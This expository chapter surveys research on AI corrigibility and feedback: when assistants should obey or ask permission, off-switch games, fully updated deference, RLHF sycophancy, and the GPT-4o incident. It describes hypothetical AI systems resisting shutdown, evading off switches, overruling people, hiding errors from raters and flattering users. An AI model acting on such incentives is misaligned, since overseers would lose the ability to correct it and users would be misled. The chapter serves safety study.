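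In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots missing features disobeyed too much. Their autonomy advantage could fall below zero, which means the person would have been better off with an obedient robot. Robots with superfluous features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct model, but they still did better than an obedient robot and eventually reached the same maximum advantage as a robot with exactly the right features.

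If the robot considers only one feature, such as price, only the cheapest and the most expensive of ten trains can ever be best, so it will overrule an order for any of the other eight. If it considers nine or more unrelated features, each of the ten trains is best for some set of weights, so the robot can make sense of any single order. If one of those features is irrelevant, such as seat colour, the robot may at first think that she chose a train for its blue seats, but her later orders will show that she doesn't care about colour. Irrelevant features give the robot more weights to estimate, which can slow its learning, but they don't leave it stuck with a wrong answer.

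In Milli and colleagues' model, the reward depends on which train the woman gets, not on whether the robot obeyed her. If she dislikes being overruled, the calculated advantage of autonomy is too high, and for some people the true figure could be negative even if the robot always picks the better train.

Mistakes in programming can do even more damage than a missing feature. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a choice between two actions. The safe one always earns 1. The risky one earns 2 for half of all people and loses 50 for the other half, and each person knows which half they belong to. In one robot out of ten, a reversed sign makes it count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. If people always gave the right order, obedient robots would earn 1.5 on average, while robots that act on their own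 estimates would average about −1.

The main theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the robot's beliefs are correct. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. This seems right for trains, where a carelessly chosen ticket does little harm and the robot's model is bound to omit something. It is less convincing when a single mistaken order could do serious harm, as with the child in the car.

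### A wrong guess about carelessness

The robot may also be wrong about how often the woman makes mistakes. Whether this matters depends on how it estimates her weights. The theoretically optimal robot combines her orders with what it knows about travellers in general. Suppose again that 90% of them prefer cheap trains, and that she orders the fast train on her first two trips. If the robot assumes she is right 80% of the time, its belief that she prefers the fast train rises to 64%, and it books that one. If it assumes she is right only 60% of the time, the belief rises to 20%, and it books the cheap one. She would have to order the fast train six times in a row before this robot booked it.

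A robot that uses *maximum likelihood estimation* avoids the problem because it ignores what other travellers want. It looks for the weights that make her orders so far most probable. It books the fast train in both cases, because a preference for the fast train best explains her two orders. The probability of her orders depends only on the weights divided by the noise level. If the robot assumes twice as much noise as there is, its estimates of all her weights double. Their proportions stay the same, so it ranks the trains in the same order and books the same one.

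This method also makes the robot more obedient at the start. The robot always follows her first order if any weights could make that order the best option. The size of the weights has to be limited, because otherwise ever larger ones would fit a single order ever better. The optimal robot, by contrast, may overrule a sensible first order, as it did with the eight customers who really wanted the fast train. But maximum likelihood discards useful information. If the robot is right about both travellers in general and how often they make mistakes, it will serve them better on average by using what it knows.

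However, people also make systematic mistakes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in its model of a person a robot can tolerate if it has unlimited data and assumes that people make random mistakes. Assuming the wrong noise level doesn't affect how the robot ranks plans, but any other error in the model may. The robot can still identify the best plan if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who usually stays in a job when leaving would be better doesn't meet that condition.

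The robot's best plan may be wrong if the robot misjudges how much the person cares about the future. A woman who keeps buying single tickets may dislike season tickets, or she may care much more about this week's spending than next month's.

Small errors in the robot's model of a person need not be disastrous. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a tiny error can lead to very wrong conclusions, but their proof relies on an invented person who behaves oddly in exactly the situations the robot observes. They also show that such cases are ruled out if, roughly, people never become less likely to choose something when it becomes more valuable to them. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the estimated weights is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Their tests on simulated biases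 and on recordings of people playing a moon-landing game gave similarly encouraging results.

### Checking the model against ten orders

Since a robot with missing features may do worse than an obedient one, it would help if the robot could find out that something is missing. Milli and colleagues propose a simple test:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders.
2. For each order separately, it estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from that order alone, and checks whether it would then have chosen the same option.
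3. If it would have done so for nearly all ten orders, it starts acting on its estimate of what the person wants, based on all the orders so far.
4. Otherwise it assumes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on.

The order for the direct train would be evidence against the model, because no combination of price and time could explain it. In the simulations, this test helped robots that were missing features, and robots with the right features did equally well with or without it.

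The test can miss errors, though. It checks each order separately, so it would not catch two orders that make sense individually but contradict each other. It also can't detect a single missing feature in the researchers' own simulations, because with ten options and nine of the ten features, some set of weights will explain any order. The test can also fail a good model. If there are many trains and only a few features matter, a careless woman may order trains that aren't best under any weights. A robot with a correct model of her preferences might then carry out her mistakes for ever.

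Carey describes another error that the test would miss. With trains, the equivalent would be a robot that treats two nine o'clock departures as the same train, although only one is direct. The woman always orders the direct one, but the robot records only that she wants "the nine o'clock", which fits its model perfectly. After ten trips it starts booking the other nine o'clock train, and it keeps doing so however often she orders the direct one.

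Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried a related idea with real people. Their robot estimates both what a person wants and β, the reliability of the person's choices. If even the best explanation fits badly, the estimate of β is low, and the robot learns little from the person's actions. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee to a table. When they were told to keep the cup away from a laptop, which the robot's model included, the robot had high confidence in the right explanation for ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model did not include, the robot had little confidence in any explanation.

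From a different starting position, however, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then became confident that those people were protecting the laptop.

In another study, twelve people pushed the arm to correct its movements. When the correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's model, such as the angle of the cup, the robot that estimated β made significantly smaller errors than one that assumed a fixed β. The errors did not differ significantly when the model included the feature. The researchers knew the right answer in every case because they had told the participants what to teach the robot.

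Bobu and colleagues point out that a richer model makes this kind of check harder, because such a model can explain almost any single action. Unnecessary features make a robot more obedient, as Milli and colleagues found, but they can also hide that an important one is missing. The robot would then need many varied demonstrations to discover the problem. Even when its confidence is low, the robot can't determine whether its model leaves out something the person cares about or is wrong about how that person acts.

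## An assistant that waits for permission

A robot that can't tell whether its model of a person is wrong can still ask before it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an assistant would have reason to ask if its only goal is to serve the person and it is unsure what she wants. The assistant is considering a single action and has three options:

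1. It can act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch first. The person receives the action's value, U, which she knows and the assistant does not.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the assistant off, which is worth 0.

Suppose an assistant with access to a woman's email has drafted her resignation letter. It estimates a 70% chance that sending the letter is worth +10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −10.

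- If the assistant sends the letter, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- If it asks and she never makes a mistake, the good letters go out and the bad ones don't, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.
- If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected value is 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

Asking is therefore better if e is below 0.3. If the assistant is 95% sure that she should resign, sending the letter is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so asking is better only if e is below 0.05. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the assistant should ask only if it expects her to be wrong less often than it would be by acting on its own judgment.

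Unwarranted confidence removes this reason to ask. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure about letters of this kind but right about only 70% of them, and she errs 10% of the time. It calculates that sending is worth 9 and asking 8.5, so it sends the letter, when sending is actually worth 4 and asking 6. If the assistant never learns what happened to her, it will make the same mistake with the next letter.

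Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a person who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off, however confident the assistant is. Her answer is useful because it depends on what is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random, the assistant would have no reason to wait for her decision.

They also consider a person who, like the woman ordering train tickets, makes random mistakes but makes fewer of them when more is at stake. With the same rule and a noise level of 5, this person would be wrong about 12% of the time when the stakes are 10, so an assistant should ask her if it is 70% sure but not if it is 95% sure. If the stakes were 20, she would be wrong less than 2% of the time, and the assistant should ask in both cases.

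Designers could try to make the assistant ask more often by making it less sure than its evidence warrants. In the researchers' simulations, this made its help less valuable, and the loss was larger when the assistant had more actions to choose from. Its help was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The assistant needs to be well calibrated, which is difficult to achieve or check without seeing outcomes.

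### When the assistant knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a person wants to delete some files, and the assistant has obtained code that might do it. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

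| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", she learns nothing about the code from the question. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she should refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she should agree. With these choices, the average over all four cases is 1.

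The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. With an assistant that always waits for permission, the average is 3/4 lower because the assistant doesn't use what it knows about the code.

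The assistant could avoid this loss by saying which code it has. She would then run the code only where it works, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to tell the person everything it knows can always leave the decision to them without loss. But few people would read everything an assistant had found in ten thousand files.

An assistant can end up deferring less to someone who is better informed, contrary to what one might expect. A second example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

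| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she can see only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for her to agree only on version 2.0. This plan is worth 1 on average. Now suppose she can see the full version number. She would like to allow type B on version 1.1, but if the assistant asks about both types, her permission will sometimes let type A run there and do harm. If the assistant asks only about type B, she can safely agree on version 1.1. The assistant then runs type A without asking, which does harm on version 1.1 but does more good than harm overall. The average rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always asked.

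Her extra knowledge made possible a better plan that required the assistant to ask less. Better communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes the best plan from always asking to almost never asking. They don't know how often this happens in practice. They also point out that acting alone may be undesirable even when it earns more points, because the points may not capture everything the person cares about.

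### What a veto hides

The person's answer in the off-switch game shows only whether she thinks the action is better than stopping. A refusal looks the same whether the action would have been slightly bad, disastrous or, if she was mistaken, good. The assistant therefore can't easily learn from refusals whether asking was worthwhile.

Suppose an assistant proposes a resignation letter to each of 100 people, and its developers find out what happened to everyone who agreed to send one. The table shows two situations that the developers could not tell apart.

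| | Assistant right 70% of the time, people wrong 10% | Assistant right 90% of the time, people wrong 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sent, went well | 63 | 63 |
| Sent, went badly | 3 | 3 |
| Vetoed, would have gone well | 7 | 27 |
| Vetoed, would have gone badly | 27 | 7 |
| Average value if people decide | 6 | 6 |
| Average value if the assistant always sends | 4 | 8 |

In both situations the developers see 63 successes, 3 failures and 34 vetoes. But asking permission adds 2 points per letter in the first and subtracts 2 in the second. More letters of the same kind would not help the developers distinguish the two, because the situations differ only in the vetoed letters.

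The developers could find out by having the assistant send a random sample of letters without asking, just as the doctor could have X-rayed some patients without a fever. But few people would want an assistant to resign from their job for them as part of an experiment. Levitt's volunteers let a coin influence such decisions, but they had chosen to toss it and could ignore the result.

Switching the assistant off also ends any chance of learning more from it. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and two possible actions ("CIRL" is an older name for assistance games). The robot proposes the first action, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot can conclude that this action is harmful, but the second might still be useful, and there are 99 rounds left. A robot that acts in her interest will therefore disobey her, stay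 on and propose the second action. Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action but lets the robot stay on. If she still chooses to switch it off, the robot has no reason to resist.

They found other difficulties that are harder to fix. People are more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single step, so a robot has less reason to defer to them about long plans. It could ask about each step instead, but a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be almost useless. If asking takes up the person's time, the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

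### Why the guarantee may not hold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare asking permission to receiving free information, which can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that this comparison fails if the person's answer can be wrong. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

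Suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears or she isn't honest with herself. Asking and obeying is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The threshold is low because wrongly refusing a good hotel loses 45 on average, while wrongly booking a bad one loses only 5.

Rob would still lose nothing by listening to Alice if he could then decide for himself. But if answers are misleading 2% of the time, a "no" leaves about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it is still worth almost 3 on average, so Rob would book it despite her refusal. Neth adds that some assistants might not want to listen at all. An agent may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts that it will process the information correctly.

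A defender of the game could reply that Rob serves Alice best by overruling a refusal that is probably a mistake, which is also the reasoning behind Milli and colleagues' autonomy advantage. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if Rob starts with sensible beliefs about hotels and Alice. The off-switch game was supposed to protect people from assistants whose designers had wrongly specified what people want. If that protection depends on the designers specifying the right initial beliefs, they may face an equally hard problem.

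Carey's robot with the reversed sign fails in a more basic way, because the error is in its reward function. A stop button doesn't help, because the robot expects to gain by continuing, no matter what it learns about the person from her order to stop.

Programmers could instead hard-wire the robot to stop when told. The person can then order the safe action and stop any robot that does something else, which earns her 0.9 on average. But if a faulty robot can avoid the place where the button works, it will. Carey tries two further repairs:

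- If the robot receives a reward of 100 for stopping, even robots without the fault stop, and nobody gets any help.
- If the reward for stopping equals what the robot would have expected from continuing, the outcome depends on a trifle. A faulty robot accepts the button if avoiding it costs 0.01 and avoids it if doing so gains 0.01.

Carey concludes that the part of a system that obeys shutdown commands should be small and simple enough for programmers to verify, and should work even if they have made serious mistakes elsewhere. The system should also have no incentive to remove this part.

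### Fully updated deference

An assistant may also stop deferring because it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is right but believes that people know. It starts pursuing one goal, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the goal was wrong.

Suppose two goals are left, each equally likely to be the right one, and pursuing one achieves nothing towards the other. If the AI picks one, it can expect to achieve 50% of what is possible. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue the right goal less skilfully than the AI would and achieve, say, 60%, which is still better than guessing. But the AI might achieve nearly 100% by staying on and learning from people which goal is right before pursuing it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

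Designers can't easily avoid the problem by making the AI believe it has nothing to learn from people's behaviour, because the AI would then also have no reason to expect people to pursue the right goal after switching it off.

The AI's refusal to switch off is dangerous because it may learn the wrong goal and no longer see any reason to listen to people. If it would learn the right goal, its refusal might do little harm. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off because they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks them the colour, is told "red", and makes red paperclips.

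The post includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach. Russell objects that an AI would become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones from the start. He adds that an AI whose goal was 0.1% off would probably still do far more for people than they could do for themselves. Yudkowsky replies that every learning rule anyone can currently state would lead an AI to a goal far from what people value. The AI would stop asking once further evidence was no longer worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain.

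According to the post, the central disagreement is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports Yudkowsky's worry, because behaviour alone cannot correct a false assumption about how behaviour relates to what people want. An AI could start out considering the right goal possible and later reject it because it misinterprets what people do. The result doesn't show how large the error would be, and Russell's argument depends on the error being small.

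### Rewarding deference separately

In the off-switch game, the assistant defers only because it expects deferring to lead to better results for the person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal of its own and ranks it first of five. The other four, in order, are keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task well. The assistant adds up its weighted scores on all five, but the weights are far enough apart that a better result on the task can't make up for acting without permission.

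Suppose we leave out the three goals in the middle, the task is worth between −10 and +10, and the assistant scores +11 for waiting and −11 for acting unasked. Waiting then earns it 22 more points, and the task can never make a difference of more than 20. The assistant therefore asks before sending the resignation letter even if it is 99.9% sure that the woman should resign, so overconfidence about what she wants can't stop it from asking.

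Nayebi proves that in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, such an assistant always waits, regardless of what it and the person each know. The assistant can also send messages in this version, so it could tell the person which type of code it has instead of wasting that knowledge. If the assistant has to learn the five scores from data, the chance that it breaks a safety rule is at most proportional to the errors in its learning and planning. Developers would still need good data on things like truthfulness and irreversible harm, which Nayebi acknowledges are hard to measure in long tasks.

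An assistant that always waits for permission can still do harm, because a person may approve a bad plan. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be deferential without being beneficial, and vice versa. The guarantee that people will be no worse off on average relies on the further assumption that they refuse any action that looks worse than stopping, given what they know.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, deals with a related problem, how to make an AI accept changes to its goal. The method can be applied to almost any goal and does not require the AI to infer what people want:

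1. Designers give the AI a free way to reject changes, so it has no reason to pay for another way of preventing them.
2. For each action, the AI predicts how well its original goal would do if it rejected all changes.
3. It receives that prediction as its reward immediately, whether or not it actually rejects changes, and has no interest in later rewards.
4. It also receives a small bonus for accepting changes.

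Suppose the task is worth 10 to the AI, unplugging its off switch subtracts 1, the bonus is 0.1, and people are about to tell the AI to stop.

| What the AI does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the task and accepts changes | 0 | 10.1 |
| Starts the task and rejects changes | 10 | 10 |
| Unplugs the switch and accepts changes | 9 | 9.1 |
| Unplugs the switch and rejects changes | 9 | 9 |

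The AI chooses the same task as before but lets people stop it. Hudson tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In one, the AI was supposed to disable unauthorized shutdown signals on the way to its destination but leave authorized ones alone. It usually did so with the transformation, but almost never with the alternatives, including a large reward for being updated. In the other world, that large reward worked nearly as well as the transformation.

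Hudson's method does not replace asking permission, since a change of goal may come too late to undo the damage, for example after the assistant has sent a resignation letter. The method also relies on people noticing that something is wrong and knowing what to change.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's one-round result, published in July 2026, offers a different kind of control. In their block-building game, a person could use a single move to steer a robot that expected signals towards the low shape. They prove that this works for any initial belief that gives the right goal some probability, as long as each possible goal has its own best signal and signalling has no downside for the person. A robot that gave the low shape only a 1% probability would still build it after the right move. This partly answers Neth's worry about initial beliefs. But the proof applies to people who choose their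 signals almost perfectly, and the game has no off switch. The person also can't signal a goal that isn't on the robot's list of possible goals.

### Why many researchers accept the losses

An assistant that always asks can achieve less than one that acts on its own. If it really is right about 95% of resignation letters and the people it serves are wrong 20% of the time, letting them decide is worth 7.5 per letter, while sending every letter would be worth 9. For everyday tasks, people may reasonably decide that being asked isn't worth this loss of 1.5, especially if the questions annoy them.

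The calculation changes if the assistant's values may be wrong. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would be a disaster that loses 10,000 points, but the assistant counts it as a benefit. Acting without permission would lose an average of 10 points per proposal from these disasters alone. People who recognized and vetoed 80% of them would save 8 of those points, more than the 1.5 they lose through mistaken vetoes.

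We can't rely on the assistant to make this comparison, because it expects the disaster to be good. This is the main reason to make deference independent of the assistant's estimate, as Carey and Nayebi propose. Mistaken vetoes are also often easier to correct. If the woman wrongly stops her assistant from sending the letter, she can usually send it next month, but she may not be able to undo what an assistant does after disabling its off switch.

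Freedman and Gleave suggest that deference can be partial. In their examples, most of the robots that failed to switch off still paused or proposed something else, and were unlikely to take the action the person had rejected. Partial deference might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, though they call for research on how reliable it is.

All of this protection depends on whether people can recognize a bad proposal. If they approve whatever the assistant suggests, as some chatbot users do, asking them prevents none of the disasters.

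## Chatbots trained on ratings given before the outcome is known

When the woman with the job offer presses thumbs-up, she approves of advice she hasn't yet followed. If people tend to approve of advice that later disappoints them, training chatbots on their ratings will make the chatbots give more of that advice.

### How ratings become a training signal

During training, a chatbot writes far more answers than people could ever rate. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict what people would say. The whole procedure is known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF:

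1. People compare two answers to the same message and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train the preference model to give every answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

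The second step uses the same rule for imperfect choices as the formal models of assistants:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Suppose 70 out of 100 raters prefer "Take the offer, you deserve better" to an answer that first asks how the smaller firm is doing financially. A preference model fits these choices if it scores the first answer about 0.85 higher than the second, since log(70/30) is about 0.85. Suppose also that 50% of people who received the first answer would be glad of their decision a year later, compared with 60% of those who received the second. The model would still score the first answer higher, because its training data contain nothing about what happened in the following year.

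Developers also use signals other than human ratings. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or did this research with it, write that training now often includes artificial examples generated from a written description of how the chatbot should behave. Anthropic calls its description a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model spec. A language model can also replace the human raters. For programming and mathematics, software can check whether the code passes its tests or the answer is right, which comes close to outcome feedback. No such test exists for advice about leaving a job. A language model that rates the advice according to a constitution may give more weight to the woman's long-term interests than a hurried human rater would, but it has no more information about how her next year will go.

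According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback is still central to training chatbots. They also tested how much a preference model favours answers that take over a user's judgement, such as telling a user who asks about their partner that the partner is a bad person. They wrote 360 conversations that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and scored the answers with a preference model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made little difference to how often the chatbot took over the user's judgement. The preference model therefore favoured such answers less than users' own ratings suggest people do, but it didn't discourage them either. The conversations were artificial, and the software that classified the answers sometimes labelled near-identical ones differently.

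### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can be wrong about the present as well as the future. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what RLHF teaches an assistant when the raters can't see everything it did. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or hide it.

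Suppose installations work half the time. A working installation is worth 10 to the user, and a failure with an error message is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −2, because the user discovers it later with no message to explain it. A user who sees a log without errors is 90% sure the installation worked, so they value it at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8.

| What the assistant does | Average value to the user | Average value as the user sees it |
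|---|---|---|
| Leaves error messages in the log | 5 | 4.4 |
| Hides error messages | 4 | 8.8 |

Training on this user's ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors, which makes the user worse off. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the assistant looks better because the rater overestimates the result more than before. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

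The second kind of failure comes from distrustful raters. Suppose the user thinks a log without errors means only a 30% chance of success, and so values it at 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. After a successful installation, the assistant could add hundreds of lines that prove it worked. If having to read them lowers the value of the result by 1, it is worth 9 instead of 10, but the user's estimate rises from 1.6 to 9. Lang and colleagues use the term *overjustification* for making the result worse to correct a rater's underestimate.

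They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their model, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The argument is short:

1. How good a behaviour looks on average, minus how good it is, equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate.
2. With enough ratings, training finds the behaviour that looks best.
3. If that behaviour is worse than the best one available, it must have a larger gap between looks and reality.
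4. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would not be fooled. If they knew that the assistant always hides errors, they would value a log without errors at 4, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic because raters seldom know what a model tends to do before they rate it.

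Developers could instead try to correct for what raters can't see. If raters saw everything and followed the usual choice rule, unlimited comparisons would reveal how much better one course of events is than another, which is all that training needs. When they see only part, developers who know what the raters believe can sometimes still work out the true reward, but not if different rewards would lead to the same ratings. The value of 8.8 fits a user for whom success is worth 10 and a hidden failure −2, but also one for whom success is worth 9 and a hidden failure 7. The first user is better off seeing the errors (5 against 4), while the second is better off not seeing them (8 against 4.5).

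More ratings of the same log will not show which user is giving them, but ratings of a different log might. If that log made the user think success was only 50% likely, the first user would value it at 4 and the second at 8. So whether developers can recover the reward depends on whether raters see enough different things. Lang and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity disappears in some cases and allows arbitrarily large losses in others. In small simulations, taking the raters' limited view into account improved the results. But developers would still need a model of what real raters believe when they see a given answer, and that model may also be wrong.

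Lang and colleagues leave out the case in which the assistant tells the person how things went. They mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. A chatbot that gives advice is often in a similar position. For example, much of what the woman believes about her prospects at the smaller firm may come from the chatbot.

### Showing raters the consequences first

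If raters go wrong because they have to predict the future, developers could show them a future before they rate. In Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, the name stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", and the paper compares this approach with ordinary RLHF. Its main test is an online shop:

1. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the prices and eight features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.
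2. The customer talks to the chatbot and buys one product or none.
3. In ordinary training, the customer then compares two such conversations and says which was better. In hindsight training, the customer first sees a simulation of what follows, such as discovering whether the television really has 8K resolution.

Buying a product that lacks the feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a product that has the feature scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so at most 1. For training, the large language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the consequences. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

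With ordinary training, customers' satisfaction rose while their results got worse. In one version, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of customers' decisions was −0.71. At least 71% of customers must have bought something without the feature they wanted. After hindsight training, the same model's average rating was 0.41, but the average value of customers' decisions was 0.18. In one example, a customer wanted to know which of three televisions had 8K resolution, and none did. The chatbot said that two did after ordinary training, and that none did after hindsight training. Tests with restaurant recommendations and online courses gave similar results.

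The researchers then recruited 200 people. Each received a shopping goal, asked the chatbot questions, and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the goal. Buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure how often people regretted a decision, in the everyday sense of regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
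|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first row would have considered the two chatbots equally good. People's immediate ratings correlated significantly with how well they had done when they used the second chatbot, but not when they used the first.

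These people were pursuing goals the researchers had given them and reading answers the chatbots had written in advance. They had less reason to be disappointed than someone who had spent their own money, and perhaps less reason to question the chatbot. Those who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so wrongly talking someone out of a good purchase would not have lowered a chatbot's second rating.

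The simulated future may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making a television sound better than it is, but this doesn't make the simulated television any better. They also repeated the training with the small chatbot's own model as the simulator, although it predicted consequences less accurately than the large simulator. Customers' decisions were then worth 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for ordinary training.

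This is a good answer to the worry that the chatbot will learn to mislead people, but the chatbot can still learn to give bad advice if the simulator is wrong. How someone will feel after a year at a smaller firm is much harder to simulate than whether a television has 8K resolution, which was already in the chatbot's table. Suppose the simulator predicts that 80% of people who make such a move will be glad, when only 50% will. A chatbot trained on those futures could describe the firm honestly and still recommend moving too often. The ratings would not reveal the error, because the raters would have seen the same mistaken futures. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages over a long period will need more elaborate simulations.

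Their theory also shows how far ahead the simulation has to look. If raters see N steps of the future, their comparison of two pieces of advice can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and the rewards are those possible in a single step. Suppose each month is worth between 0 and 1 to the woman and she discounts by 10% per month, so that her whole future is worth at most 10. Three months of hindsight could then leave an error of up to 6.6, a year up to 2.5 and two years up to 0.7. A simulation that ended after her first weeks in the new job would add little to her immediate impression.

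Training on immediate ratings of shopping conversations also made one chatbot worse at detecting invented facts in answers to general questions. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, no better than guessing, whereas after hindsight training it was 58%. All these models were small and already old in 2025, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

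OpenAI provided a much larger example by accident. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the chatbot had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later said it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

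In its 2 May post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each seemed useful, including an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

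The ratings also played a part in the decision to release the update. A small group of users had tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the chatbot's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Letting users try two versions and keeping the one they prefer is a sensible check for many faults, but it can't catch a fault that people enjoy, because it relies on the same immediate approval as the training.

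### Approval in more than a million conversations

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude provides the most extensive evidence on how approval relates to harm in ordinary use. They looked for three ways a conversation could lead someone astray. If the woman asked Claude about leaving her job, it might give her a false idea of her chances elsewhere (a distorted belief). It might persuade her to put salary above the creative work she actually cares about (a distorted value judgement). Or it might write a resignation letter that doesn't reflect her wishes, which she then sends (a distorted action).

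An automated system classified the 1.5 million conversations, all from one week in December 2025, by how likely each was to have such effects. Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Users had mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, with questions such as "what should I do?", and few objected to the answers.

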